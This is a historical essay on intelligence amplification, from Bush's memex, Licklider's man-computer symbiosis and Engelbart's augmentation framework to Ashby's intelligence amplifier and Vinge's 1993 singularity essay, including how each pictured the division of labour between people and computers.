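# From Engelbart and Licklider to 1990s intelligence amplification

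## Background: two programmes thirty years apart

Intelligence amplification (IA) means increasing people's effective intelligence, usually by coupling them to computers, rather than building a separate artificial intelligence (AI). Two groups drew up programmes for it about thirty years apart. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued that people would think better in partnership with interactive computers, which few people had ever used. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, proposed intelligence amplification as a route to greater-than-human minds, and a circle of futurists argued over the prospect for years afterwards.

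Licklider and Engelbart wanted better tools for scientists, executives and military commanders with hard problems, while Vinge was concerned with the end of the human era. Yet much of the equipment Vinge hoped for (networks, better interfaces, shared databases) was of a kind that Engelbart's laboratory had been building in the 1960s.

### Bush and the memex

Almost every account of the pioneers of hypertext and interface design begins with Vannevar Bush's magazine article *As We May Think* (1945), as *50 Years After "As We May Think"* (Simpson, Renear and colleagues, 1996) notes. Bush had coordinated the war work of some six thousand American scientists, and in the article he asked what they should do next. He suggested they turn to the scientific record, because researchers were publishing far more than anyone could consult. Mendel's laws of genetics, for example, had gone unnoticed for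 a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to extend it.

Bush blamed much of the difficulty of finding information on indexing. A library files an item in one place, under one class, so the reader has to work down to it through subclasses, then start again for the next item. The mind works by association, with one thought suggesting another. Bush wanted a machine that could do something similar, and he called his imaginary device the "memex".

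The memex was a desk with slanting screens on top, a keyboard, and a store of microfilm inside. A user who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill the store. The memex's essential feature was the trail. To make one, the user named it, entered the name in a code book and typed it on the keyboard. The two items to be joined appeared side by side on the screens, and the user tapped one key to join them. The machine marked both items with the trail's code word and a pattern of dots, readable by a photocell, that gave the other item's index number. After that, whenever one item was in view, the user could press a button to bring up the other. Any item could belong to many trails.

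Bush's example is a reader who wonders why the short Turkish bow beat the English longbow in the Crusades. He ties an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history book, then adds a side trail through textbooks on elasticity and a page of his own analysis. Years later he photographs the whole trail for a friend, who puts it into his own memex.

Bush wrote that mature thought has no mechanical substitute. He believed machines could take over only repetitive thought, in which he included arithmetic and formal logic. Near the end of his essay, he wondered whether a machine might one day pick up the signals in a typist's arm nerves, or pass sound to the nerves of deaf people without first turning it into vibration. He offered this only as a suggestion. The idea of a direct link to the nervous system was therefore in print half a century before Vinge's essay, but Bush wanted the link to store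 and retrieve recorded information faster and did not plan to increase the brain's own powers.

### Computing in 1960

In 1960, a large computer cost too much for one person to sit at it and think. Programmers usually worked by batch processing, in which they handed in decks of punched cards and came back later for a printout. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an auxiliary machine copied the cards to magnetic tape, and a monitor program on the main computer read the jobs from the tape, according to Multicians, a website on the history of the Multics operating system. Programmers learned of their mistakes when the printout came back. In *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) estimated that each program bug lost the programmer several hours, if not a complete day.

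Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, made the same complaint with a story about a military commander who formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over by the time it produces a 20-foot sheet of paper, which only suggests a tactic for further study.

Many computers could plot graphs on an oscilloscope, and at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory the engineer Wesley Clark designed machines that people could work at directly through a display. But Licklider wrote that generally available computers had nothing better for immediate communication than an electric typewriter.

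Time-sharing was one remedy. A supervisor program runs each user's program in turn for a short burst, so that everyone gets a turn within about 0.2 seconds, roughly a human reaction time. With n people active, each sees about 1/n of the machine's speed. That loss hardly matters for debugging, since each step needs little computation. The experimental system that Corbató and colleagues built at MIT served three people at typewriters while running batch work in the background. Users could now interact with the machine by typing, though still without pictures, and they soon found a delay of even a fraction of a minute exasperating.

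### Licklider and Engelbart

Licklider (1915–1990) came to computers from the study of hearing. According to *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003), which draws on his papers, he earned a doctorate in psychology in 1942 and worked at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory before moving to MIT, where in 1951 he joined a study of air defence as its "token psychologist". Clark showed him one of the Lincoln Laboratory machines, which intrigued him. In 1957 he moved to the acoustics firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman and persuaded it to buy a digital computer. His March 1960 paper used the name "man-computer symbiosis" for a close working partnership in which human and computer each do the part of thinking they do best.

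Two years later he was able to fund the idea as the first director of the Information Processing Techniques Office, a post he held from 1962 to 1964. The office was part of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had a larger budget for computer research than any other federal agency. He divided the money among a handful of organisations. Eight of the first nine that the office funded in 1963 had projects related to time-sharing.

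Engelbart (1925–2013) had been a radar technician in the US Navy. Barnes (1997) writes in *Douglas Carl Engelbart* that he read Bush's article towards the end of his service in the Philippines, and that it inspired him to make a career of improving tools for knowledge and communication. Before starting that career, he finished his degree, took an engineering job in California and became engaged. The Monday after his engagement, he realised that he had no goals left.

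Engelbart (1986) recalled his reasoning over the next few months. He thought a problem's complexity multiplied by its urgency was a fair measure of how hard mankind would find it. He believed that both factors were rising and that their product was growing faster than people's ability to cope, so an engineer might do the most good by raising that ability. In early 1951, though he had never worked with a computer, he pictured himself at a large cathode-ray console, working in ways that changed before his eyes.

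Engelbart took a doctorate at Berkeley, where interactive computing was not an acceptable research subject, and joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1957. A small Air Force grant in 1959 let him begin the report he finished in October 1962, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). In it he defined his aim, which he called "augmentation", as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it, by improving tools, language, methods and training together.

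Engelbart had trouble finding sponsors. In 1961 one agency told him that Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to find programmers. When Licklider arrived at ARPA in late 1962, Engelbart was, as he put it, figuratively standing at the door with his report and a proposal, and by early 1963 he had a funded project. The project grew into a laboratory that built the oN-Line System (NLS), which Engelbart's team demonstrated to more than a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco in 1968. SRI sold the project to Tymshare in 1977.

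### Vinge and the 1990s circle

Vinge presented *Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Vinge (1993) opened with the claim that technology was about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that this would change life on Earth as much as the rise of humankind had. He wrote that he would be surprised if such entities appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

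Some of his most attentive readers were Extropians, members of a transhumanist movement around the philosopher Max More and his Extropy Institute, which ran conferences and a mailing list. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond the current limits of body and mind. Other important participants in these discussions were Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist; Dan Clemmensen, a contributor to the debates over the singularity; Robin Hanson, an economist; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and the youngest of the four. "Singularitarian" is a convenient label for people in and around this circle who expected the singularity and wanted to bring it about or steer it. It does not fit everyone who took part, and Hanson in particular was often a critic.

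| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Bush publishes "As We May Think" |
| 1951 | Engelbart commits his career to augmenting the human intellect |
| 1956 | The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby writes about amplifying intelligence |
| 1957 | Engelbart joins SRI; Licklider joins Bolt, Beranek and Newman |
| 1960 | Licklider publishes "Man-Computer Symbiosis" |
| 1962 | Engelbart completes his framework report; Licklider takes over ARPA's computing office |
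| 1963 | ARPA begins to fund Engelbart's project |
| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion" |
| 1968 | Engelbart's team demonstrates NLS in San Francisco |
| 1977 | SRI sells Engelbart's project to Tymshare |
| 1993 | Vinge presents his paper on the singularity |
| 1995 | Engelbart and others speak at MIT on what they owe to Bush |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky argue over why Engelbart's tools did not take off |

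### Singularity, superintelligence and the two routes

The technological singularity, in Vinge's sense, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and earlier predictions fail. Vinge was not the first to use the word this way about history. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled him speaking of an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant only ordinary technical progress at an ever faster pace. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it progress would bring only a glut of riches.

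He took the mechanism from Good. If a machine far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities, including designing machines, it can design a better machine, which can design a better one still. Later writers call this recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in intelligence increases the ability to make the next. Engelbart had a related strategy on a human scale, which he called "bootstrapping". His team would use the tools it built to build better tools.

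A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs perhaps a million times faster. A strongly superhuman mind is qualitatively better. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at high speed, which might never reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of thought.

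Vinge listed four ways such minds could arise: computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that their users could fairly be called superhuman, or biology might improve the natural human intellect. He observed that most people thought only of the computers. He grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name "Intelligence Amplification", and thought it was very likely the easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind.

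IA and AI therefore differ in whether the intelligence ends up in a person with equipment or in a machine that needs no person. The Computer History Museum's account of Engelbart's life describes this as an early fork in computing between Engelbart and his contemporaries in AI. Vinge drew a less sharp division, since he expected each kind of research to feed the other and both to lead to the singularity. He also used the term IA very broadly, counting any improvement in people's access to information as amplification in some sense. He thought a Ph.D. with a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. The memex would also qualify under so broad a definition, which makes it easy to find ancestors for the idea but harder to show that any of them mattered.

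### Three questions and the evidence for them

How much did 1990s writers take from Licklider and Engelbart? How did "augmentation", which for Engelbart meant better tools, language, methods and training, come to include changes to the brain? And does amplification keep humans in charge, as many of its supporters have hoped, by keeping a person in the system that does the thinking?

The founding texts show what Engelbart and Licklider each proposed and when, but not whether anyone read them or whether their proposals worked. Records of the SRI laboratory come closer to showing whether the proposals worked, because they describe what a team built and used every day. But the team members were enthusiasts who designed their own tools, so they don't represent people in general well.

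The best evidence of influence is a record of who read, met or paid whom. Licklider certainly funded Engelbart, because both the money and the project left records. Recollections are weaker evidence. Barnes credits Bush's article with setting Engelbart's course, while Engelbart's own account of his 1951 vision starts with the radar consoles he used to service. Both accounts may be right, but memories can change over thirty-five years. Speakers at the 1995 MIT symposium also had good reason to be generous in crediting Bush, since its organisers conceived it as a "posthumous Festschrift" for him.

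Vinge uses the phrase "human/computer symbiosis" for one of his suggested projects, thirty-three years after Licklider used "symbiosis" in a title, but the shared word doesn't prove that Licklider influenced him. Vinge may have taken it from Licklider, directly or second hand, or equally from biology, since he cites Lynn Margulis on mutualism as a driving force in evolution. His reference list contains neither Licklider nor Engelbart, though he may still have read them.

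The 2008 dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky provides a different kind of evidence. They used Engelbart's laboratory as a test case for theories about self-improving systems. Failing to account for a known case counts against a theory, but this is a single case, and several explanations fit it. Measurements of people working with computers are the firmest evidence on whether a person and a computer together do better than either alone, for the tasks and machines tested. They provide little evidence about which would be in charge once the machine became much more capable than the person.

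## Licklider's 1960 case for man-computer symbiosis

Licklider's paper opened the first issue of a journal on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It is eight pages long and describes no working system. Licklider wrote that there were many man-machine systems in 1960 but no man-computer symbioses, and he wanted engineers to develop one.

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. The larva of the wasp *Blastophaga* lives and feeds in the ovary of the fig tree, and no other insect pollinates the tree, so neither species can do without the other. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would form an equally close union before many years had passed, and that together they would think as no human brain had ever thought. The analogy is loose because he never said what the computer would gain. He needed it for the idea of two dissimilar partners that each supply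 something the other lacks.

### Between extended man and artificial intelligence

Licklider distinguished man-computer symbiosis from older machinery, which he described as "mechanically extended man," a phrase he borrowed from J. D. North of the British aircraft firm Boulton Paul. In such a system, the operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extends his arm or eye.

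Licklider saw the reverse in large computer systems. Engineers had set out to automate everything, and the remaining operators mostly did the jobs they had failed to automate. He thought North might call such systems "humanly extended machines". His main example was SAGE, the US Air Force's air-defence network of radars and computers.

Kita found two earlier versions of the argument in Licklider's papers. "The Truly SAGE System", a draft from August 1957, proposes centres where scientists and engineers would share a large computer through displays, pencils and microphones. The other is an oral report that Licklider gave to the Air Force in November 1958. It begins with a joke at the expense of full automation, in which a president presses a golden button and a computer announces that it is glad he asked that question. Licklider was also asking for money, and the Air Force later paid for most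 of the work behind the 1960 paper.

Licklider took artificial intelligence seriously. A program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, and it made similar mistakes. Other programs played chess or recognised patterns, and he thought they could rival people in restricted areas.

### Two aims

A conventional program solves a problem that someone has already formulated. The programmer has to foresee every alternative, and if an unforeseen one arises, the computation stops until somebody extends the program. Licklider granted that this discipline can help people think clearly, and that anyone who can think a problem through in advance does not need symbiosis.

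But many problems are very hard to think through in advance. Licklider believed people would solve them faster by trial and error, following their intuition while the computer turned up flaws in the reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution. He thought other problems could not even be formulated without a computer, and quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said the real question was "What is the question?" Licklider's first aim was therefore to have computers help formulate problems as well as solve them.

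Licklider's other aim was to let people and computers make decisions together as events unfolded. He wanted to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague whose skills supplement one's own. He thought a company president could usually wait for a briefing, but a military commander might have ten minutes to make a critical decision.

### The time study

Both aims assume that a computer could take over a useful part of thinking. Licklider found nothing like a time-and-motion study of the mental work of a scientist or engineer, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he made one with himself as the only subject. He tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. Keeping records soon became his main activity, so he settled for less detail than he had planned.

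Licklider spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, to make a decision or to learn something he needed to know. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but when the graphs were finished he saw the relationships immediately. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had used the same measure of speech-to-noise ratio. It took him several hours to calculate comparable results, and then a few seconds to find what he wanted to know.

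*J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988) records Licklider's memory of a similar case. His student Jerry Elkind had plotted the results of some tracking experiments on a hundred or so sheets of graph paper, too many to take in at once. They marked the points with heavy blobs, spread the sheets across the floor of an MIT building and looked down from a mezzanine, where the pattern was obvious.

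Because Licklider studied only himself, his results can show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. He admitted that his sampling was inadequate, and wrote that he hoped his own case was not typical but feared it was. He published no log or total of hours, so readers cannot check the 85 percent figure. He also decided for himself which hours counted as preparation. He was drafting his plan for shared computers that same summer, which gave him a reason to notice clerical work.

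Even if the figure is right, it is only an upper limit on the time a computer could have saved. If a machine had done all of the preparatory work instantly, Licklider would have finished 100 hours of work in 15, between six and seven times as fast. If it had done half, he would have worked less than twice as fast. His study did not use a computer, so he could not tell which was more realistic. In 1988 he remembered expecting interactive computing to multiply productivity by two, three, four or even ten.

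With a computer, Licklider might also have chosen different problems, a benefit that the arithmetic above leaves out. He was embarrassed to find that his choices had depended more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on his intellectual ability.

### The division of labour

Licklider divided the labour between people and computers by comparing their abilities. He wrote that people are "noisy, narrow-band devices", but that their nervous systems have many channels active at once and they can change their own plans as new information arrives. He described computers as fast and accurate but limited to one or a few elementary operations at a time, which they carry out as programmed.

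| Part of the work | People | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Set the goals and supply the motivation, "at least in the early years" | No part |
| Hypotheses | Form hypotheses, ask questions, think of mechanisms and models | Turn hypotheses into testable models and test them against data |
| Criteria and evaluation | Define the criteria, judge the computer's contributions, guide the line of thought | Make elementary evaluations of proposed actions where there is a basis for formal statistics |
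| Routine work | Say, perhaps roughly, what they want | Calculate, transform data, plot graphs, run simulations, display results |
| Rare or unforeseen cases | Handle them, and fill gaps where no program applies | No part |
| Diagnosis and pattern matching | Take the lead | Do as much as is profitable, in a secondary role |

Licklider expected the line between the person's contribution and the computer's to blur. For example, both might find relevant precedents for a decision, and the computer might then suggest the action that the person already favoured.

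The qualification about goals is easy to miss because the paper's opening summary omits it and simply assigns the goals to people. Licklider justified most of the other assignments by comparing skills, but for this one he wrote only "of course". He was predicting whether people or computers would be better at each task, and he proposed no way to keep people in charge of the goals after the early years. Later writers have nevertheless used much the same division as a safety argument. Licklider claimed that the partnership would do much better than a person alone, but not that it would outperform a computer alone, a comparison that later tests of human–computer teams include.

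### Five prerequisites

None of the necessary equipment existed, and Licklider listed five areas in which engineers would have to make progress.

One person thinks too slowly to keep a large computer busy, so Licklider counted on time-sharing. He pictured a "thinking center," 10 or 15 years away, that would combine the functions of a library and a shared computer. Wide-band lines would connect these centers in a network.

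To hold any appreciable part of the technical literature, a computer would need billions of bits of memory, costing billions of dollars. Licklider proposed to store mainly the numerical data and the references, and to leave the rest in books. He also expected cheaper, more compact memory that a computer could read but not erase.

**Memory organisation.** People look for things by name or by pattern, and a computer that searches item by item is too slow for them. Licklider's most detailed suggestion was the "trie", invented by his colleague Edward Fredkin. The computer begins at a fixed register with one cell for each letter of the alphabet. The cell for a word's first letter holds the address of a second register, in which the cell for the second letter holds the address of a third, and so on. Directions to the stored item come at the end of the word. "Man" and "many" share their first three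 steps, which saves space. A user who finds nothing under "Egan, J. P." can go back a step or two and find "Egan, James".

Instructions in a computer language specify every step, whereas people usually give one another goals. Someone traveling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, doesn't write down every turn beforehand. Licklider saw two remedies. Programs might work out their own procedures for reaching a stated goal, or a person might call ready-made routines by name and combine them like words in a sentence. He thought the ready-made routines would come sooner, but few people were working on them.

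Licklider wanted a surface on which the person and the computer could both write and draw, and a large wall display for teams. He also discussed speech recognition, because he thought one could hardly take a general or a company president away from work to learn typing. He thought a truly symbiotic system would need to recognise about 2,000 words, and that developing one might take five years.

Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, compared these forecasts with what happened. He thought cloud computing had borne out the forecast of thinking centres. But speech recognition had taken about 62 years to become good enough for casual use, and most people had ended up working alone with a keyboard and mouse instead of drawing on a shared surface.

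### How long the partnership would last

Early in the paper, Licklider wrote that symbiosis was probably not the final form of complex technology. He thought it entirely possible that electronic or chemical machines would one day outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human. To avoid argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Until then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers, working closely together, would make the main intellectual advances. This partnership differs from that of the fig tree and the wasp because Licklider expected that machines would eventually no longer need people.

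Licklider probably meant the concession he made in 1960, though his wording leaves some doubt. The word "other" suggests that he counted himself among the enthusiasts, but Kita takes it to mean enthusiasts other than the researchers Licklider had just cited. "Avoid argument" may mean that he merely wanted to change the subject. Still, he told Aspray and Norberg that he had expected a long interval, of unknown length, before machines took over. He contrasted this view with that of Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who valued interactive computers chiefly as a convenience for writing AI programs.

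Licklider took his dates from an Air Force study group, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left 20 years, and he allowed five for developing symbiosis and 15 for using it. He kept the five years fixed but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", so the interim could end anywhere between 1975 and 2465.

According to Kita, Licklider's 1958 report had put the wait at 10 to 20 years, so the 1980 date was near the late end of his range. Ten years from 1958 would have left only three years of use after 1965. But his case for funding required only that the interim last long enough to justify five years of research, and he expected the interim to be the most creative and exciting period in intellectual history.

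Ivan Sutherland, Licklider's successor at ARPA, was less impressed by semi-automatic systems. In 1965 he imagined a laboratory where mathematicians used a computer to help prove theorems, and said the laboratory would become useless once a machine could prove new theorems by itself. But Sutherland also thought this was far off, so the two men disagreed more about what deserved attention than about what would eventually happen.

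At the end of 2023, Karpathy judged that Licklider had been right to expect a long interim. He thought computers had only begun to make progress in general thinking during the previous year or so, 58 years after the interim was due to start. He also considered the programs that had impressed Licklider in 1960 to be false starts, which would mean Licklider had misread the evidence for how soon the interim might end.

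### Paying for both

Licklider arrived at ARPA in October 1962. Officials in the Defense Secretary's office thought he had come to run research on command and control. He told them at every opportunity that his mission was interactive computing, and argued that command and control depended on it.

Licklider recalled to Aspray and Norberg that he had about $14 million. Seven or nine million was already committed to the System Development Corporation in Santa Monica, and he disliked its reliance on batch processing. He hoped to support about ten laboratories and thought none could do much on less than $300,000. He wanted several close together because a result from one isolated group might not convince anyone.

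Robert Taylor, who later held the same post, recalled in his preface to Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990) that most computer manufacturers and computer-centre directors had opposed time-sharing as a waste of machine time, but that Licklider had persisted. Taylor also credited him with providing the research base for some of the first American doctoral programmes in computer science, at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. Memorial volumes tend to be generous to their subjects, but the grants are documented.

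Licklider's preference for time-sharing could hinder interaction. Engelbart had proposed a workstation with its own computer. Licklider asked him instead to connect a display to the System Development Corporation's machine in Santa Monica, hundreds of miles away, and Engelbart remembered the first year as very unproductive.

Licklider also funded artificial intelligence. In 1961 he had advised the Air Force to fund it alongside symbiosis. Kita reports that four of the first nine organisations he supported from ARPA received money for AI: the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Stanford, the System Development Corporation and MIT. The MIT grant set up Project MAC, and Licklider insisted that it include AI as well as time-sharing and graphics.

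Kita argues that the AI work served Licklider's larger plan, since better programs could improve communication between people and computers. His 1957 draft supports her argument: he wrote that coupling the two would be simpler if engineers developed the machine partly in man's image. Personal ties probably mattered too. Minsky had attended his seminar at Harvard, and both Minsky and McCarthy had been consultants to his group at Bolt, Beranek and Newman. By his own account, he looked for the brightest people he could interest in the field. Whatever his reasons, he did not treat amplifying people and building thinking machines as rival programmes.

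### Licklider and Taylor in 1968

In April 1968 Licklider and Taylor published "The Computer as a Communication Device", which the Digital Systems Research Center volume reprints. It was about groups, whereas the 1960 paper had mostly concerned one person and one computer. It began with a prediction that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face.

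Licklider and Taylor argued that each person at a meeting has a different mental model of the project, which nobody else can inspect. They defined communication as "cooperative modeling", in which people build, maintain and use a model together. To do so, people have to put their models where others can see and change them. A shared computer could let them do this, unlike a telephone.

Licklider and Taylor's main example was a project review that Engelbart had organised at SRI. The participants sat at tables arranged in a square, five to a side, around six television monitors. Each speaker's outline appeared on the screens, and the speaker could call up the detailed files behind it. Anyone could use a nearby mouse to move a pointer visible to everyone. Licklider and Taylor reported that the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. This was an impression, since they had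 no ordinary meeting to compare it with, and they admitted that some of their colleagues felt a "religious zeal" for interactive computing.

In 1968, Licklider and Robert Taylor estimated the cost of working through a computer at 16 dollars an hour for each user, about the same as flying from Boston to Washington for a day's work. They expected the price of processing to fall to about an eighth in six years. They also expected each user to have an OLIVER, a set of programs that would store information about its owner's friends, values and priorities and handle minor matters for them. It was named after the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who had the idea.

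Near the end they asked whether being online would be a privilege or a right. They warned that if only a favoured part of the population had the advantage of "intelligence amplification", the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. The phrase thus appeared under Licklider's name 25 years before Vinge's essay. Unlike the 1960 paper, the article has no passage on machines that outgrow their human partners. It describes programs as supplementing people's abilities rather than competing with them, and the inequality it warns about is between people with and without a console.

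## Engelbart's 1962 framework for augmenting human intellect

While Engelbart was working on his 1962 report, people joked that he was looking for an "intelligence amplifier". The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had proposed a machine by that name in 1956. Engelbart eventually accepted the term but used it to mean something quite different.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Ashby (1956) asked in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* whether people of average ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect, mainly social and economic ones. Tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200, so he saw little hope in looking for a genius. He suggested that the Romans may have thought of breeding stronger slaves for heavy work, but the advance came when people learned to use power from nature. A modern workman's muscles supply about a tenth of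 a horsepower, while his machines can supply a thousand horsepower. An amplifier with the same ratio would let a person bring an IQ of a million to a problem.

An IQ score compares people with one another, so an IQ of a million has no clear meaning. Ashby needed a quantity that a machine could multiply, and he chose selection. He noted that any random process will produce every answer if it runs for long enough. A doodling child might write cos²x + sin²x = 1. The equation has 13 symbols, and about 50 possible signs give roughly 2⁷³ strings of that length. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as a code, they spell out the equation more than 100,000 times a second. The child is just as ready to write that the sum equals 2, so he isn't a mathematician. After training he writes fewer equations, because he rejects the false ones.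 Ashby concluded that solving a problem means selecting an answer from the possibilities.

Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select by comparing selection to power. Medieval engineers could have argued that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in, since no system of levers does. Yet a stoker keeps a whole factory running by using a little energy to shovel coal into the furnace, and the burning coal supplies the rest. Similarly, a gardener who chooses a sieve has selected something that will pick out the stones for him.

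Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. Ashby's one-bit choice has determined this larger selection. However, bits do not measure difficulty, and the secretary's task takes little intelligence because somebody has already put the directory in order.

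Ashby's machine would search automatically. Its designer connects the system with the problem, such as an economy, to a second system that can come to rest only under certain conditions. Ashby's examples included fewer than 100,000 people unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. Until the conditions hold, a random source keeps making changes. His Homeostat worked like this on a small scale. It had four interacting boxes of components, and whenever its four needles were not stable at their central positions, it changed the boxes' settings to another of about 300,000 random combinations. Ashby had provided the combinations and the goal without working out which combinations would succeed.

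The obvious difficulty is how long the search takes. Suppose an economic plan consists of three numbers: the ratio of coal to oil, the annual investment in heavy industry, and the gap between skilled and unskilled wages. If each has 100 possible values, there are a million combinations, and testing one per second takes eleven and a half days. If the machine can settle each number separately, it needs at most 300 tests, or five minutes. In Ashby's example of a thousand numbers, testing every combination would take 10^2000 tests, while settling the numbers separately would take 100,000, or a little over a day. He thought real economies probably divide into separate parts often enough to help, but admitted that nobody had explored this adequately. He also proposed searching in a model where possible, as Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. He concluded only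 that the method might work.

Ashby's term gave intelligence amplification its name, but his machine was closer to artificial intelligence. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared the machine to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power, but a driver steers all the time. In a dictionary entry on the idea, Krippendorff writes that people contribute by choosing the criterion and building the machine, and that the designer need not know the full range of alternatives. The user could therefore receive an answer without understanding why it worked. The editor who reprinted Ashby's paper under the heading *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* noted that artificial intelligence programs commonly use the same basic process.

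### Augmentation and the H-LAM/T system

Engelbart wanted to make people more capable of understanding and solving complex problems. By this he meant a mixture of faster and better comprehension, faster and better solutions, and some grasp of situations that had previously been too complex. The problems he had in mind were those of diplomats, executives, scientists, attorneys and designers, and might last twenty minutes or twenty years. He wanted a way of life in which hunches and trial and error existed alongside powerful concepts and electronic aids, rather than a set of "isolated clever tricks".

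Engelbart thought it unlikely that intelligence limited people's effectiveness. He argued that a person from a culture without cars, offices or telephones has the same senses, muscles and mental abilities as anyone else, but cannot drive through traffic or call a committee meeting. Step-by-step training can teach that person to do both. The difference must therefore come from what people have learned and the equipment they use, which Engelbart called "augmentation means". The argument shows that these means matter a great deal, but intelligence could still limit an engineer or a diplomat who already has them.

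Engelbart divided the means into four classes. The table applies them to writing a memo, which was one of his examples.

| Means | Definition | In writing a memo |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Physical objects for comfort or for handling materials and symbols | Pencil, paper, typewriter |
| Language | The concepts a person uses to model the world, and the symbols attached to them | The idea of a memorandum, and its name |
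| Methodology | The methods and strategies a person uses to organise work towards a goal | Planning, composing, copying and distributing in a suitable order |
| Training | The practice that makes the other three usable | Skill in drafting and typing |

Engelbart used the term "H-LAM/T system" for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained. He attributed both the writing of a memo and the ability to write it to this whole system. Everyone who functions well in a modern society is already part of such a system, so a computer would add to their existing augmentation.

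The system carries out three kinds of process. Explicit-human processes take place entirely inside a person, such as planning a short memo in one's head. Explicit-artifact processes take place inside a device without human intervention, such as the movement of a typewriter's linkages after a finger has struck the key. Composite processes combine the two, and Engelbart believed that most professional work was composite. Planning a long memo, for example, is a composite process because the writer needs notes and successive drafts.

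Every process consists of smaller ones. Muscle movements make up a pencil stroke, strokes make up letters, and writing a memo may be one step in organising a committee. Some of the person's effort goes into deciding which step to take next. Engelbart compared this supervision to a network of contractors, each of whom plans a job, hires subcontractors and checks their work. In the H-LAM/T system, one person has to do the thinking for all of them. Engelbart therefore expected significant gains even from a computer that helped only with supervision, since the person would have more time and attention for the problem itself.

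### The writing machine

Engelbart's clearest example is an imaginary typewriter that, in effect, copies and pastes on paper. It prints each character with a code that a sensor can read, using special ink and small changes to the character's shape. When the user moves a stylus, connected to the machine by a wire, along a line of printed text, the machine types the same words again. It can store what the stylus reads, so the user can sweep quickly over a passage and look for the next one while the typing catches up.

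The immediate benefit is less retyping, but Engelbart was more interested in the new ways of working it would allow. A writer who can copy passages easily doesn't have to begin with an orderly draft. He can put down his thoughts as they occur to him, let each one suggest others, and compile a new version when the draft becomes too complicated. Because his records are easy to update, he can also keep special files that he uses and adds to as he works, which would previously have taken too much effort to maintain. With these files, he can try still more complicated methods of working.

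A small change to a low-level ability, such as copying text, can reorganise the top of the hierarchy because many higher processes use that ability and each can change to take advantage of it. Changes can also move downwards, when a new method at the top uses a simple ability that the person had but could not previously exploit. Engelbart concluded that designers should consider the whole hierarchy at once. If they looked only at typing, they would count the keystrokes saved and miss most of the gain.

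Engelbart had experienced the problem that his imagined writing machine was meant to solve. For eight years he had kept his notes on cards with holes around their edges. Notches in the holes marked the subject and source of each note, so he could pull out the relevant cards with a needle. He once tried to write a memo on a research project this way, with a separate card for each thought. He soon had cards about what the memo should achieve, how to organise it and what to put in it, and each group divided further. Copying statements from card to card was tedious, he had no convenient way to link related cards, and he eventually lost track of the structure.

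That experiment supports his claim that clerical work can prevent a person from using a better method. But it was one man's attempt at one memo, and it didn't test what would happen if the clerical work were removed. Someone with a faster copying device might simply write longer memos.

### Symbols and ways of thinking

Engelbart suspected that better tools for handling symbols would change how people think. He described three stages in the development of human intellect so far. People first learned to manipulate concepts in their minds without words. They then attached symbols to the concepts, so that a shepherd with twenty-seven sheep could remember a number instead of the appearance of every animal. Later they moved some of the work outside the mind, using a stick in the sand or a pencil and paper. In a fourth stage, computers would rearrange external symbols under a person's direction.

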